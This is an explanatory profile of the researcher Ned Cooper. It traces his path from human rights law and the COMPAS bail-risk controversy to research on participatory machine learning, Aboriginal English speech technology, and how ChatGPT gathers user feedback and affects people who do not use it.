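# Ned Cooper: career and research on public participation in AI

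## Who is Ned Cooper, and how did he come to AI research?

Ned Cooper is an Australian researcher and former lawyer who studies how people can take part in shaping the AI systems that they use or that affect them. He works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them. Most of his work concerns participatory machine learning (participatory ML), which involves users and affected people in designing and developing systems that learn from data. He is one of the first two people to graduate with a PhD in Cybernetics from the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026). He has since taken a postdoctoral post at Cornell University in the United States.

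### Law, policy and strategy

Cooper holds a Bachelor of Laws with first-class honours from the University of Technology Sydney. Before his research career, he spent almost a decade working in human rights law and large-scale technology infrastructure. He traces his interest in law to his schooldays in New South Wales, where he noticed that Aboriginal children "got a lot more attention from the government, including the police", as he told ANU for an undated profile written early in his PhD. At law school, he was less interested in individual cases than his classmates were. He said in a 2022 interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, *Tackling the social questions in tech decisions*, that he wanted to know which failures in social and economic systems bring people to court.

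The order of his early jobs is only partly clear. MINT Lab's *Ned Cooper*, a profile by a research group that lists him as an affiliate, mentions two employers without dates: Transparency International, for which he worked on anti-corruption efforts and election monitoring in Guatemala, and Nous Group, a consultancy, for which he worked on projects in Australia and the United Kingdom. Either job could have come before or after his time at the Aboriginal Legal Service (NSW/ACT), where he was working in 2017.

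The Aboriginal Legal Service (2025) represents Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, runs programmes such as bail support, and campaigns to change the systems that affect its clients' lives. Cooper worked there on criminal defence cases and as a policy officer, and the policy work led him to AI.

### The COMPAS report

In 2017 Cooper was advocating for bail reform and preparing a submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission about criminal laws that affect First Nations people. While doing this work he read *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS, a product of the American company Northpointe, scores a person's risk of reoffending on a scale up to 10, using 137 items that are either answered by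 the defendant or pulled from criminal records. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores when setting bond, and judges in Wisconsin saw them at sentencing.

The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. COMPAS did somewhat better than a coin flip. Of the people it rated likely to reoffend, 61 per cent were arrested again within two years. For violent crime the figure was only 20 per cent. The tool made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had been labelled higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent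 of white defendants had been labelled lower risk, against 28.0 per cent of Black defendants. After the reporters adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, COMPAS was still 45 per cent more likely to predict a future crime for Black defendants than for white defendants, and 77 per cent more likely to predict a violent one.

Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. The figures at least show that an overall accuracy rate is not enough to judge such a test. A false "high risk" score can lead a court to deny bail, while a false "low risk" score does the defendant no harm, so a tool can be wrong equally often about two groups and still do far more damage to one. But ProPublica measured errors in the scores, not detention, so the ANU profile goes too far when it reports that wrongly flagged Black defendants stayed in jail before trial at nearly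 twice the white rate.

Race was not one of the 137 items, but the questionnaire asked, for example, whether a parent had ever been to jail or prison. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told the reporters that leaving out items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, reduces accuracy. Cooper had a similar worry. New South Wales was then considering changes to how its courts set bail, and a risk tool there would have drawn on government records. He told ANU that there is a great deal of data on Aboriginal communities "because they've been tracked and traced their whole lives". If police watch one group more closely than another, that group will have more recorded offences for the same conduct, and a model trained on those records will rate its members as higher risk because of the extra policing. Cooper thought technology could amplify this bias or speed it up, but he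 did not think technology created it.

When the profile appeared, New South Wales still didn't have the system he feared, one that used machine learning for bail decisions. Results from one Florida county cannot predict how an Australian tool would have performed. The argument about records still applies there, because it depends on how the data was produced and hardly at all on which company wrote the software.

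### Choosing who gets better broadband

Cooper later became Manager, Network Strategy, at NBN Co, the government-owned company behind Australia's national broadband network, and kept volunteering for the Aboriginal Legal Service. He wanted to connect more people in rural Australia. Part of his job was to find areas that the company might move from one broadband technology to another. His team used data science for this, including machine learning, and people often framed the task as finding the areas that were cheapest and quickest to upgrade.

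He came to see it as a choice about values. In a 2022 interview with the ANU School of Cybernetics, he listed questions that the techniques did not always account for: who uses broadband most, who would use it more after an upgrade, who stands to benefit most, what help people need besides a faster line, and who should be deciding all this. If these questions go unasked, a ranking by cost and speed benefits whoever lives where the work is cheap, even if no one at the company intended that. The case is more ordinary than COMPAS and in some ways more useful, because Cooper was among the people choosing, and he doesn't mention the households on the list having any say.

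Cooper had thought law was the best place to intervene against social harm, but he now saw technological systems as equally important and becoming more so. He spent weekends reading about AI and concluded that "you can't just critique these systems without understanding how they operate", which to him meant learning to build them. He taught himself some data science and computing and looked for somewhere to study in Australia.

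### The 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics

He found the 3A Institute at ANU. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had spent around two decades at the chipmaker Intel, started it in September 2017 with Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, according to InnovationAus.com's *Cybernetics and the future of policy*. The institute set out to create a new branch of engineering for AI and for cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with sensing and acting in the physical world.

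The ANU School of Cybernetics' *about 3a institute* presents the three As, autonomy, agency and assurance, as sets of questions. Autonomy covers whether a system that could run by itself should do so at all. Agency covers how much a system may decide without a person, and who can override it. Assurance covers safety, regulation and how to satisfy the public that a system is safe. The institute later added three more themes, one of which, intent, is very close to Cooper's later research. Intent covers whom a system serves and the power relationship between the people who commission it, those who build it and those whose lives it affects.

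The institute's main teaching programme was the Master of Applied Cybernetics. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), its first students took part in seminars, workshops and lab work from February to November 2019. They analysed industry cases and learned enough programming, hardware and networking to build their own cyber-physical systems. Each student then did an individual final project with an industry or research partner.

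In January 2021 the institute became the core of a new School of Cybernetics, "the first new school at the ANU in decades", as Bell put it in ATSE's *Systems thinking, thinking systems, and the potential of empty spaces*. (The School's graduation notice gives the founding year as 2020, but its general pages give 2021.) The ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* defines cybernetics as the science of control and communication in complex systems, including computers, the human body, governments and cultures. The central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off, and the new temperature becomes its next input. Engineers, biologists, anthropologists and others developed this way of thinking together in the twentieth century. The School's version includes people and the environment in the loop, so the loop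 for a bail tool, for example, would include the judge who reads the score and the police whose arrests supply the next round of data.

Cooper came across the institute in 2017, followed it for a couple of years while he built up his skills, applied in 2019 and joined the second cohort in 2020. Much of the study was remote because of the pandemic. His classmates included computational neuroscientists, engineers, artists and people from government, and he liked that the course went beyond optimising an algorithm for some metric. He did his final project with a Google research team and continued to collaborate with them after completing the degree in 2021.

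Cooper was one of four in his cohort to continue to a PhD, and in May 2022 he was in his first year. He saw the doctorate as continuing his earlier work. Citing the scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, he told ANU that law and computing both depend on architecture, in that changing one statute or one component has effects elsewhere in the system. He also thought it matters in both fields who does the writing. The HCI researcher Alexandra Zafiroglu supervised his thesis, *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development* (2025).

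### Participation, and the appearance of it

The idea that users should help design computer systems is much older than modern AI. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, researchers worked with trade unions to give workers a say in the computer systems arriving in their workplaces, and participatory design grew out of those projects. Large American companies took up the method in the same period, but their aim was better office products at lower cost, as *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts. Involving users helped close the gap between designers and the people doing the daily work. Customers benefited somewhat, but the people who took part did not necessarily benefit, and the process was very unlikely to give them more power.

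Participatory ML inherits both motives. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe it as encouraging the inclusion of end users and people affected by a system in its design and development. Including affected people matters a great deal in a case like COMPAS, where the court is the user and the defendant is an indirect stakeholder, someone who is affected by the system but doesn't use it.

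Participation-washing means involving people superficially, so that a project looks inclusive but gives them no real power over it. Sloane and colleagues warned machine learning researchers against it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which sorted participation into work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates the difference. People whose data trains a model without consent or payment are participating as workers. A company that holds a single focus group to learn users' preferences is consulting them. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which the community helps decide how to build a model and whether to build it at all. In the case of bail, a consultation might ask Aboriginal defendants how a risk score should appear on the page, but only participation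 as justice would allow their communities to refuse the score.

### Where he publishes

Computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed research at conferences, and Cooper has published at several, including CHI, FAccT and EACL. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the leading conference in HCI. He first presented there in New Orleans in May 2022, with a review of community-collaborative research, which is computing research done with an organised group or community rather than only with individual users. CHI also published his 2024 paper with Zafiroglu, and *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), which he wrote with Guridi and other colleagues while he was at Cornell.

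Cooper is the fourth author of Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues' *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), which appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). FAccT brings together work on the social effects of computing systems. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson's *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) was a short paper at EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL's conferences are the main outlet for research on language technology.

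| Year | Post or publication | Institution or venue | First author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Anti-corruption and election work, Guatemala | Transparency International | – |
| Undated | Strategy and policy projects | Nous Group | – |
| 2017 | Lawyer and policy officer | Aboriginal Legal Service (NSW/ACT) | – |
| Before 2020 | Manager, Network Strategy | NBN Co | – |
| 2020–21 | Master of Applied Cybernetics | ANU | – |
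| 2022 | *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* | CHI | Yes |
| 2022 | *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* | Participatory Design Conference | Sole author |
| 2022 | Proceedings of OzCHI, the Australian HCI conference | ACM | Co-editor |
| 2023 | *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* | Preprint | Sole author |
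| 2024 | Cooper and Zafiroglu, *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* | CHI | Yes |
| 2024 | Cooper and colleagues, *It's how you do things that matters* | EACL | Yes |
| 2024 | *Constraining Participation* | Preprint | Yes |
| 2024 | *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* | *Big Data & Society* | No |
| 2024 | *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* | Preprint | No |
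| 2024, 2025 | Two group papers on design and generative AI | DIS companion volume; ICMI | No |
| 2025 | Hutchinson and colleagues, *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* | FAccT | No |
| 2025 | *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* | CogSci | No |
| 2025 | Cooper, PhD thesis | ANU | Sole author |
| By 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher | Cornell University | – |
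| 2026 | Cooper and colleagues, *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* | CHI | Yes |

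## What did he work on with Google researchers?

Cooper began working with Google's People + AI Research team during the final project of his master's degree, and they later studied how computing researchers collaborate with communities. During his PhD he was also a Student Researcher at Google Research, where he worked on speech and language technology for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, according to MINT Lab.

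### Twenty years of computing research with communities

Cooper had done community work as a lawyer but never on a computing project, and his colleagues at Google were only starting to do more of it. He told the ANU School of Cybernetics that they all wanted to know how to do this work responsibly. They started by reviewing other researchers' published work, and the review became the first study in his thesis. Five of its seven authors worked at Google, one of them through a contractor. The other two were Cooper and Gillian Hayes, a professor at the University of California, Irvine.

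*A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (Cooper, Horne and colleagues, 2022) reviews papers on projects where community members helped to develop technology. Cooper and his colleagues searched five databases for peer-reviewed work in English from January 2000 to July 2021 and found 1,397 texts. They excluded papers that only studied a community or only asked one to judge an existing product. Two authors screened the same 50 abstracts to check that they agreed, and one author then screened the rest. They read the remaining 66 papers in full and kept 47. About half of the projects took place in the United States and Canada, and ten of the papers involved First Nations communities.

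The authors found seven themes, which roughly follow the life of a project:

- defining the community partner
- building relationships
- using the community's own knowledge and practices
- sharing control
- working in repeated cycles and adapting the plan
- making sure both sides benefit
- sharing results and keeping up the relationship afterwards

Researchers shared control much more often at some stages than at others. In 33 of the 47 papers they shared control over planning and running the data collection, and in 27 over developing the technology. Only four papers described sharing control of the data analysis. In 33 papers the researchers had mostly identified the problem themselves, with some collaboration, while in 14 they relied on the community to identify it. Practitioners of action research, an older tradition of research done jointly with the people concerned, regard defining the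 problem and analysing the data as the two stages where community involvement matters most. These stages matter because the people who define the problem usually decide that a new piece of technology is the answer, and those who analyse the data decide what the project found.

These figures are based only on what researchers reported, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. A team may have shared the analysis with community members without mentioning it. The review also left out anything communities published outside academic venues, so it relies only on researchers' accounts of how well they shared power. Cooper and his colleagues had taken part in such projects as researchers but never as community members.

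They put much of the problem down to how computing research is funded and published. They wanted funders to support the early stage in which researchers and a community work out what a project should be, and publishers to take more interest in the skills that community members gain. They also proposed four changes of method:

- Let communities define themselves, including communities that exist mainly online.
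- Create forums where people can contest existing technology, instead of always working towards consensus.
- Use what communities know to change research methods, and not just to adapt the usual methods to a new setting.
- Measure the benefits to a community, and keep measuring after the project ends.

One measure the team suggested was the research profile or profitability of the researchers' organisation relative to the benefits to the community. This was quite a pointed suggestion, since most of the team worked at Google.

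When Cooper presented the review at CHI in 2022, several people in the audience raised the question of time. Building relationships is slow, while computing research has "a relentless focus on publication", as he told the ANU School of Cybernetics. One team in the review had spent 18 months, a large part of a PhD, setting up a community advisory board. Cooper planned to work on the problem with a couple of people he met at the conference. More time isn't a complete answer, though, because every extra round of workshops requires more from the participants, and many marginalised communities are used to outsiders who come for a short project and then disappear.

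### What "process" means

Cooper's next study with Google researchers was about Indigenous languages. He wrote it with Courtney Heldreth of Google Research in the United States, who had worked on the review, and Ben Hutchinson of Google Research in Australia. The paper lists Cooper under ANU, with a note that he did the work while at Google Research.

Cooper and colleagues point out that government policy, not a lack of software, put Australia's Indigenous languages in danger, although technology companies often assume that people will use a language more if software supports it. Until the mid-twentieth century, the government forced Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to learn English and forbade them to speak their own languages in government and mission schools. Of more than 250 languages spoken before colonisation, just over 120 are still in use or being revived, and more than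 90 per cent of these are endangered.

Between October 2022 and June 2023, the team interviewed 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. Twelve were non-Indigenous and five were Aboriginal. Seven were mainly linguists, seven worked in computing and three worked in community-based research. The team first approached people they knew of through published work, then asked them to recommend others.

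They use "process" to mean how researchers and a community deal with each other throughout a project, and "artefacts" to mean what the project produces, such as datasets, models and accuracy scores. All 17 interviewees said that a project has to start from a community need, and that recognising one takes a long-term relationship. The authors draw on the interviews and earlier literature to recommend a cycle of steps. Researchers ask a community about its goals for its language, and work through its representative bodies, which can balance power better than personal contacts alone. The two sides then negotiate who controls and owns the results. Data collection should itself benefit people, for instance by teaching them about the technology. Because "apps and websites are disposable", as one interviewee put it, the data should end up in an archive that the community can still open years later.

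Researchers also want tools that work for many languages, which conflicts with the needs of any one community. Several interviewees suggested designing for one community first, then reusing the result as a "digital shell", a template that others can fill in and change. The authors present their cycle as a way to manage this conflict but do not think it removes it. They also want conferences to make the engagement process a core criterion when reviewing papers on Indigenous languages, which would give researchers a career reason to do the slow work.

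The recommendations sound sensible, but the evidence for what communities want is second-hand. The authors say they have limited insight into community perspectives, and they interviewed no one from a Torres Strait Islander community.

### Aboriginal English and speech recognition

Some of the interviewees thought technologists should pay attention to languages, including Aboriginal English, that communities use to deal with the wider economy, schools and health services. Google took this up in a project with the University of Western Australia (UWA). Hutchinson wrote the 2025 paper about the project's design with linguist Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Nyungar scholar Glenys Collard, both at UWA, and Cooper, who was at ANU.

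Hutchinson and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English. It grew out of forced contact between Indigenous people and English-speaking settlers, and developed from a pidgin that spread from the Sydney area. It has its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, but other Australians often mistake it for bad English. Speakers may drop or add an "h", use double negatives, or say "My niece, she did it". Some words come from older Indigenous languages, such as "dardy", which means good or good-looking in Nyungar. The lightest forms are close to standard Australian English, while the heaviest are ones most speakers of standard English can't understand.

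Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with written transcripts. It does badly on sounds and words that are rare in those recordings, and recordings of Aboriginal English are scarce. Developers also tend to assume that each word has one correct spelling, but Aboriginal English is mainly spoken and has no nationally adopted way of writing it.

Hutchinson and colleagues list four risks of deploying a system for Aboriginal English. Some people may not want it because they prefer to switch to standard English when they talk to a machine. It may work for one region or style of speech and fail for others. When it makes mistakes, speakers may blame themselves. It may also erase forms that matter to people's identity when it turns speech into the spellings of a mainstream dictionary.

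They don't list surveillance as a risk, but a system that understands Aboriginal English well would also make it easier for police or government agencies to search and monitor what Aboriginal people say. They do observe that speakers often don't know when a voicemail service is transcribing them, but they mention this while describing the benefits of better transcription.

### How the project collects speech

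Rodríguez Louro and Collard had previously recorded Aboriginal English through "yarning", in which a group tells stories without set questions. Yarning produces natural speech, but it had also brought up stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. The two researchers keep those recordings closed and did not want to gather such material for a technology company. For the Google project, an Indigenous-owned firm, Goorlil Consulting, drew pictures to prompt speakers instead. *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025) gives fishing and going to the shops as example topics. The team probably loses some natural speech this way, but speakers are less likely to give a company something they would regret sharing.

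The project pays participants, who can record at home. It covers Queensland, Alice Springs, and the southwest and the Pilbara in Western Australia. Indigenous research assistants led by Collard are to check the recordings and delete culturally unsafe material before anyone shares them. The project also hires Indigenous people to manage collection and check transcripts, and the University of Western Australia's *The Language Lab* lists three Nyungar research assistants.

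An Indigenous team led by Rodríguez Louro assembled 776 YouTube videos, about 111 hours, to write transcription guidelines. They counted someone as speaking Aboriginal English only if they heard at least two features that set it apart from standard Australian English. Under the first guidelines, transcribers keep borrowed words as spoken, with an English translation added, and also keep tags such as "unna" and "inni" at the ends of sentences.

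Spelling also matters when the team tests the software. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the reference is "Blak artists from Gadigal Country" and the software writes "Black artists from Cadigal Country", two of the five words differ. The error rate is therefore 40 per cent, even though Gadigal and Cadigal are both accepted names for the same people and Country in the Sydney region.

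Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words doesn't fix this. Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" is a one-letter error, but so is writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja", even though Kukatj and Kukatja are unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. Only people who know the names can tell that the first error is harmless and the second is serious. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore plan to build a list of accepted spellings into the score, and to ask Aboriginal community members how much exact spelling matters to them.

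With Cadigal on the list, the error rate in the example falls to 20 per cent. "Blak" is a harder case because Indigenous people chose that spelling deliberately. If the list treats "Black" as equivalent, the error rate falls to zero even though the software has replaced the speaker's spelling with the mainstream one. That hardly matters in a voice search, where only a computer reads the text, but it could matter a lot in a message to a relative. A good score for one use could therefore hide a failure in another, so the list needs to depend on who will read the transcript.

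### Who decides

The project gives Indigenous people more say than a few company focus groups would. The researchers invited Aboriginal scholars to join an advisory committee before securing funding. Hutchinson says in SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English* that the committee will vet the recordings before Google gets them. UWA owns the dataset and controls its licensing, and Google receives a licence to use it commercially.

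Google funded the project and chose its goal. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from having full control over the goals, and that there is little research on what speakers of Aboriginal English need. They support their claim that better speech recognition would be useful by citing Cooper's interviews with researchers, most of whom were not Indigenous. Those interviews also led Cooper and his co-authors to recommend that Indigenous people own or co-own data. Ownership by a university, even one with Indigenous data governance, does not fully meet that recommendation.

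The research agreement, signed in November 2023, has a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. It acknowledges that Australian protocols "may be relevant" and commits Google and the university to work out together how far those protocols should apply, but it doesn't specify the outcome.

Research done inside a company can show what a willing company will agree to, and the ownership terms and the decision against yarning are useful precedents. It shows much less about what happens when a community wants something that the company doesn't. Hutchinson works for Google, and Google pays for the UWA project, so the people describing the arrangement have a stake in it. Much of their paper describes plans, since the team had not yet collected and checked the data. They warn, citing *Power to the People?*, that participatory projects run through corporate structures risk co-optation.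 They do not compare Google's gains with the community's, although the 2022 review had suggested that researchers make this comparison.

Some results have since appeared in *‘We gotta act white’* (Rodríguez Louro, 2025), where speakers of Aboriginal English describe their experiences with voice technology in Indigenous-led interviews. The technology often failed them, and some put on what they called a "professional white voice" at home just to phone a friend. Some blamed themselves when it failed, and one wondered about having a low IQ. They hoped the technology would improve and wanted it to understand words like "dardy", though they warned that Aboriginal people don't all sound the same. This is better evidence of demand than the project had at the start, and it supports the warning about self-blame. The article reports no error rates, so it doesn't show that the new data has improved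 anything.

At the launch in February 2025, SBS reported that Google services were due to support Aboriginal English in mid-2026, but that this could be delayed. In August 2026, the University of Western Australia page still described building the dataset as future work and listed no release.

### Who should weigh the harms of generative AI?

Cooper and Hutchinson also wrote a short, more theoretical paper with Glen Berman of ANU and Wesley Deng of Carnegie Mellon University for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) criticises the lists of possible harms that researchers use to evaluate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or speech.

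Such lists usually cover one kind of technology, such as language models or image generators. Berman and colleagues ask readers to imagine lists for different social settings instead. Organising a list by technology makes the technology look like the main cause of harm and its developers look like the people who should deal with it. It also puts very different things together, such as "community erasure" and "intellectual property and ownership", as if a developer could trade one off against another.

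They object that harms depend on where and how people use a system, so no one can list them all in advance. They add that some harms have no common scale, and that choosing which harms to measure is an exercise of power.

Indigenous languages are their main example of the second claim. A model may work worse in an Indigenous language than in English, and collecting more recordings or text is one way to fix that. But some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge, including language data, and passing it on to their children. A developer who looks only at the performance gap will see a reason to collect more data. Berman and colleagues think the community should lead the decision about whether to do so.

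They therefore want governance to come before evaluation, with affected communities deliberating over how to balance harms and holding those who deploy the systems to account. This doesn't make the harms easier to compare. A community choosing between better software and tighter control of its language faces the same dilemma as the developer, but it has a much better claim to make the choice. It would still need some idea of what might go wrong, and the authors accept that lists of harms can help with that.

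The Aboriginal English paper, published the following year, lists four risks from the finished system and five from the project. Hutchinson, Cooper and their co-authors wrote this list for one variety of English in one country, and deliberately did not fit it into the general lists. Setting up the governance is harder, and Berman and colleagues treat practical recommendations for that as outside the scope of their paper.

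## What did his doctoral research find about participation in AI?

Cooper's thesis consists of four studies: the 2022 review of community projects, interviews with people who run participatory projects, a survey of ChatGPT users, and an analysis of how ChatGPT affected law, education and work. The studies range from work on small projects, where researchers and participants know each other, to work on ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users within about two months. Cooper argues that this growth in scale turns participation from a relationship into a procedure. He also argues that universities and companies reward technical expertise more than what participants know, and that this imbalance gets worse with scale.

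### The people who bring participants in

Cooper uses the term "participation broker" for someone who brings participants into a machine learning project and turns their contributions into inputs for the system. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 brokers for an hour each between November 2022 and mid-2023. They first contacted authors from a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They gave priority to projects outside North America and Europe, but half of the interviews were about projects in the United States. Ten brokers worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government.

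Brokers decide who counts as a participant. They usually chose the intended users of a system, such as doctors for a diagnostic tool, and found them through organisations they already knew. Indirect stakeholders were much harder to involve. One American academic said the field was "nowhere near having patients participate" in developing algorithms, and that "innovation is not a consensus-building process". Requiring a group to agree on everything can block a useful tool, but patients could have a say over how a hospital uses their data, for example, without everyone having to agree on the design.

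Participants often share what they know as stories or complaints, but a model needs data in a fixed format, such as a picture with one label from a set list. Brokers had to "fit" what participants shared into that format. Some ran tutorials to explain why a project needed objects in different places and lighting. Without that understanding, one broker said, "the data is rubbish". Participants who helped with labelling sometimes became frustrated when the conversation narrowed from their own problems to the categories a classifier required. The brokers had the final say over those categories.

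Most interviewees said model development was the hardest stage to open to participation. Data scientists make many choices while processing data and training a model, and outsiders would need far more support to join in than they need for labelling. Brokers knew of few dependable tools for this. Some also thought the stage mattered less than the others: "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," one said. They preferred to involve people in evaluation. In some projects in the Global South, participants could judge whether a model was good enough to deploy, which gave them real power, but only late in the process. The brokers had started most of the projects themselves, and several began with a demonstration of a model, which makes it harder for a group to conclude that it doesn't need machine learning.

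The work also earned brokers little credit. Publication venues favoured results that generalise, and data scientists disliked having less time for technical questions. Cooper and Zafiroglu nonetheless want brokers to become advocates who teach end users about machine learning, learn from them in return, and argue for their interests inside research and development. They also want brokers to treat the frustration and refusal of indirect stakeholders as feedback. Some interviewees already did part of this. But a broker whose employer is building the system will find it hard to argue against building it, and more training won't remove that conflict of interest.

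Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed no participants, so they relied solely on the brokers' accounts of what participants gained. They also looked for projects that other researchers considered successful. This makes their discouraging findings more convincing, because ordinary projects probably do worse. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and conducted 12 interviews. They also found that projects tended to inform or consult people and seldom made them equal partners.

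### Feedback through ChatGPT

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to prompts. Developers often adjust LLMs through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, then train the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also use ratings from ordinary users in this process. OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

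When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it asked users to report harmful outputs and new risks, and ran a competition for free-form feedback with prizes of $500 in credits. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied the feedback features in ChatGPT itself. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, developer forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 76.0 per cent had clicked thumbs up or down, 62.9 per cent had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29.0 per cent had written comments. These figures are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT users in general give feedback, because Prolific recruits first had to answer a screening question about whether they gave feedback.

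The survey asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote their latest comment. The most common main reason was to contribute to AI development, and the least common of the listed reasons was to express a social or ethical concern. Only 11.2 per cent had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

Cooper and Zafiroglu then analysed the interface's affordances, meaning what its features make easy, hard or impossible for a given user. They used a framework by Jenny Davis with six mechanisms:

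- Request: OpenAI asked for comments in its own terms, with checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless.
- Demand: people had to prompt ChatGPT before they could give feedback, so non-users had no way in.
- Encourage: a thumb or a comparison took one click, which favoured quick and frequent ratings, and the comments people wrote were mostly about performance.
- Discourage: each user gave feedback alone, with nowhere to discuss an answer or submit a view as a group.
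- Refuse: users could not revise their feedback if they changed their minds. Entering the same prompt again hardly helped, because the model would probably give a different answer.
- Allow: people could still discuss ChatGPT on X, Reddit or OpenAI's forum, although it was unclear whether any of this reached the developers.

Davis's framework also covers who a feature works for. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, and daily users were more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but both associations were weak.

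The description of the interface is reliable because anyone could check it by opening ChatGPT, but the claim that its design steered people towards performance is less certain. Users may simply run into more wrong answers than ethical problems, and one of the checkboxes was about harm. Comparing interfaces could have separated these explanations, but the survey covered only one. Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that the survey relied on what people remembered doing and that it reached early adopters. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63.1 per cent were men. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) raises a similar worry that data from early users builds the preferences of a tech-savvy group into chat models in general.

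By May 2024, users who clicked thumbs down saw a set of categories instead of the earlier empty text box. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the thumbs were still there in August 2026, and OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a piece of feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. This gives users a good reason not to report harmful answers about private matters. Other companies' tools have problems too. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products in a collaboration with eBay and found feedback features that were hard to locate, unclearly worded and designed with little thought for what users get out of them.

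### Three disruptive events

ChatGPT affects many people who never use it. Cooper and the sociologists Skyler Wang and Margaret Eby considered the position of these people in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2023), which *Big Data & Society* published in 2024. They define a disruptive event as one where an institution's usual way of handling a problem stops working because of a new system. They chose three such events that the media covered widely between March and May 2023.

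The first concerned Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia. ChatGPT produced a false claim that he had gone to prison over a foreign bribery scandal, which he had exposed as a whistleblower. Hood heard about this from voters, and his lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023. OpenAI rejected the defamation claim, but prompts about Hood later returned an error message, and he eventually dropped the case. Wang and colleagues ask what would happen to someone without lawyers if an employer looked them up and believed a false answer.

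Teachers had relied on Turnitin, which compares students' essays with existing texts and so could not reliably catch newly generated writing. OpenAI released its own detector two months after ChatGPT. It caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. At those rates, if ChatGPT wrote 20 of 100 essays, the detector would catch about five of them and wrongly accuse about seven students. Early research also found that such detectors often misjudged non-native English speakers.

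In the third event, employees pasted confidential material into ChatGPT at work. Three Samsung engineers did so shortly after the company lifted its ban on the tool, and Samsung then reinstated the ban. A company of that size can build a private chatbot for its staff, but smaller firms may have to choose between risking leaks and going without one.

Wang and colleagues use these cases to argue for "social-centered" AI. Developers usually test whether a model gives an individual user false, biased or toxic answers. A social-centered evaluation would also study how the model changes relations between people, and between people and institutions such as courts and schools. It would include people who don't use the system, use ethnography and participatory research as well as large-scale statistics, and continue for years. Wang and colleagues suggest involving social scientists and affected communities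 at the planning stage, then releasing a system in steps, rather like a drug trial, starting with groups it is likely to affect heavily. They accept that this would slow AI development and that companies would still choose which communities to involve.

Three cases from the news can't show how common such harms are, and the authors deliberately looked for negative ones. Hood's case also supports their argument less well than the others, because a more accurate model would have prevented the harm to him, and developers already test for accuracy. The education case is stronger, because the school would still have a problem even if the model wrote every essay perfectly.

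### From deliberation to contestation

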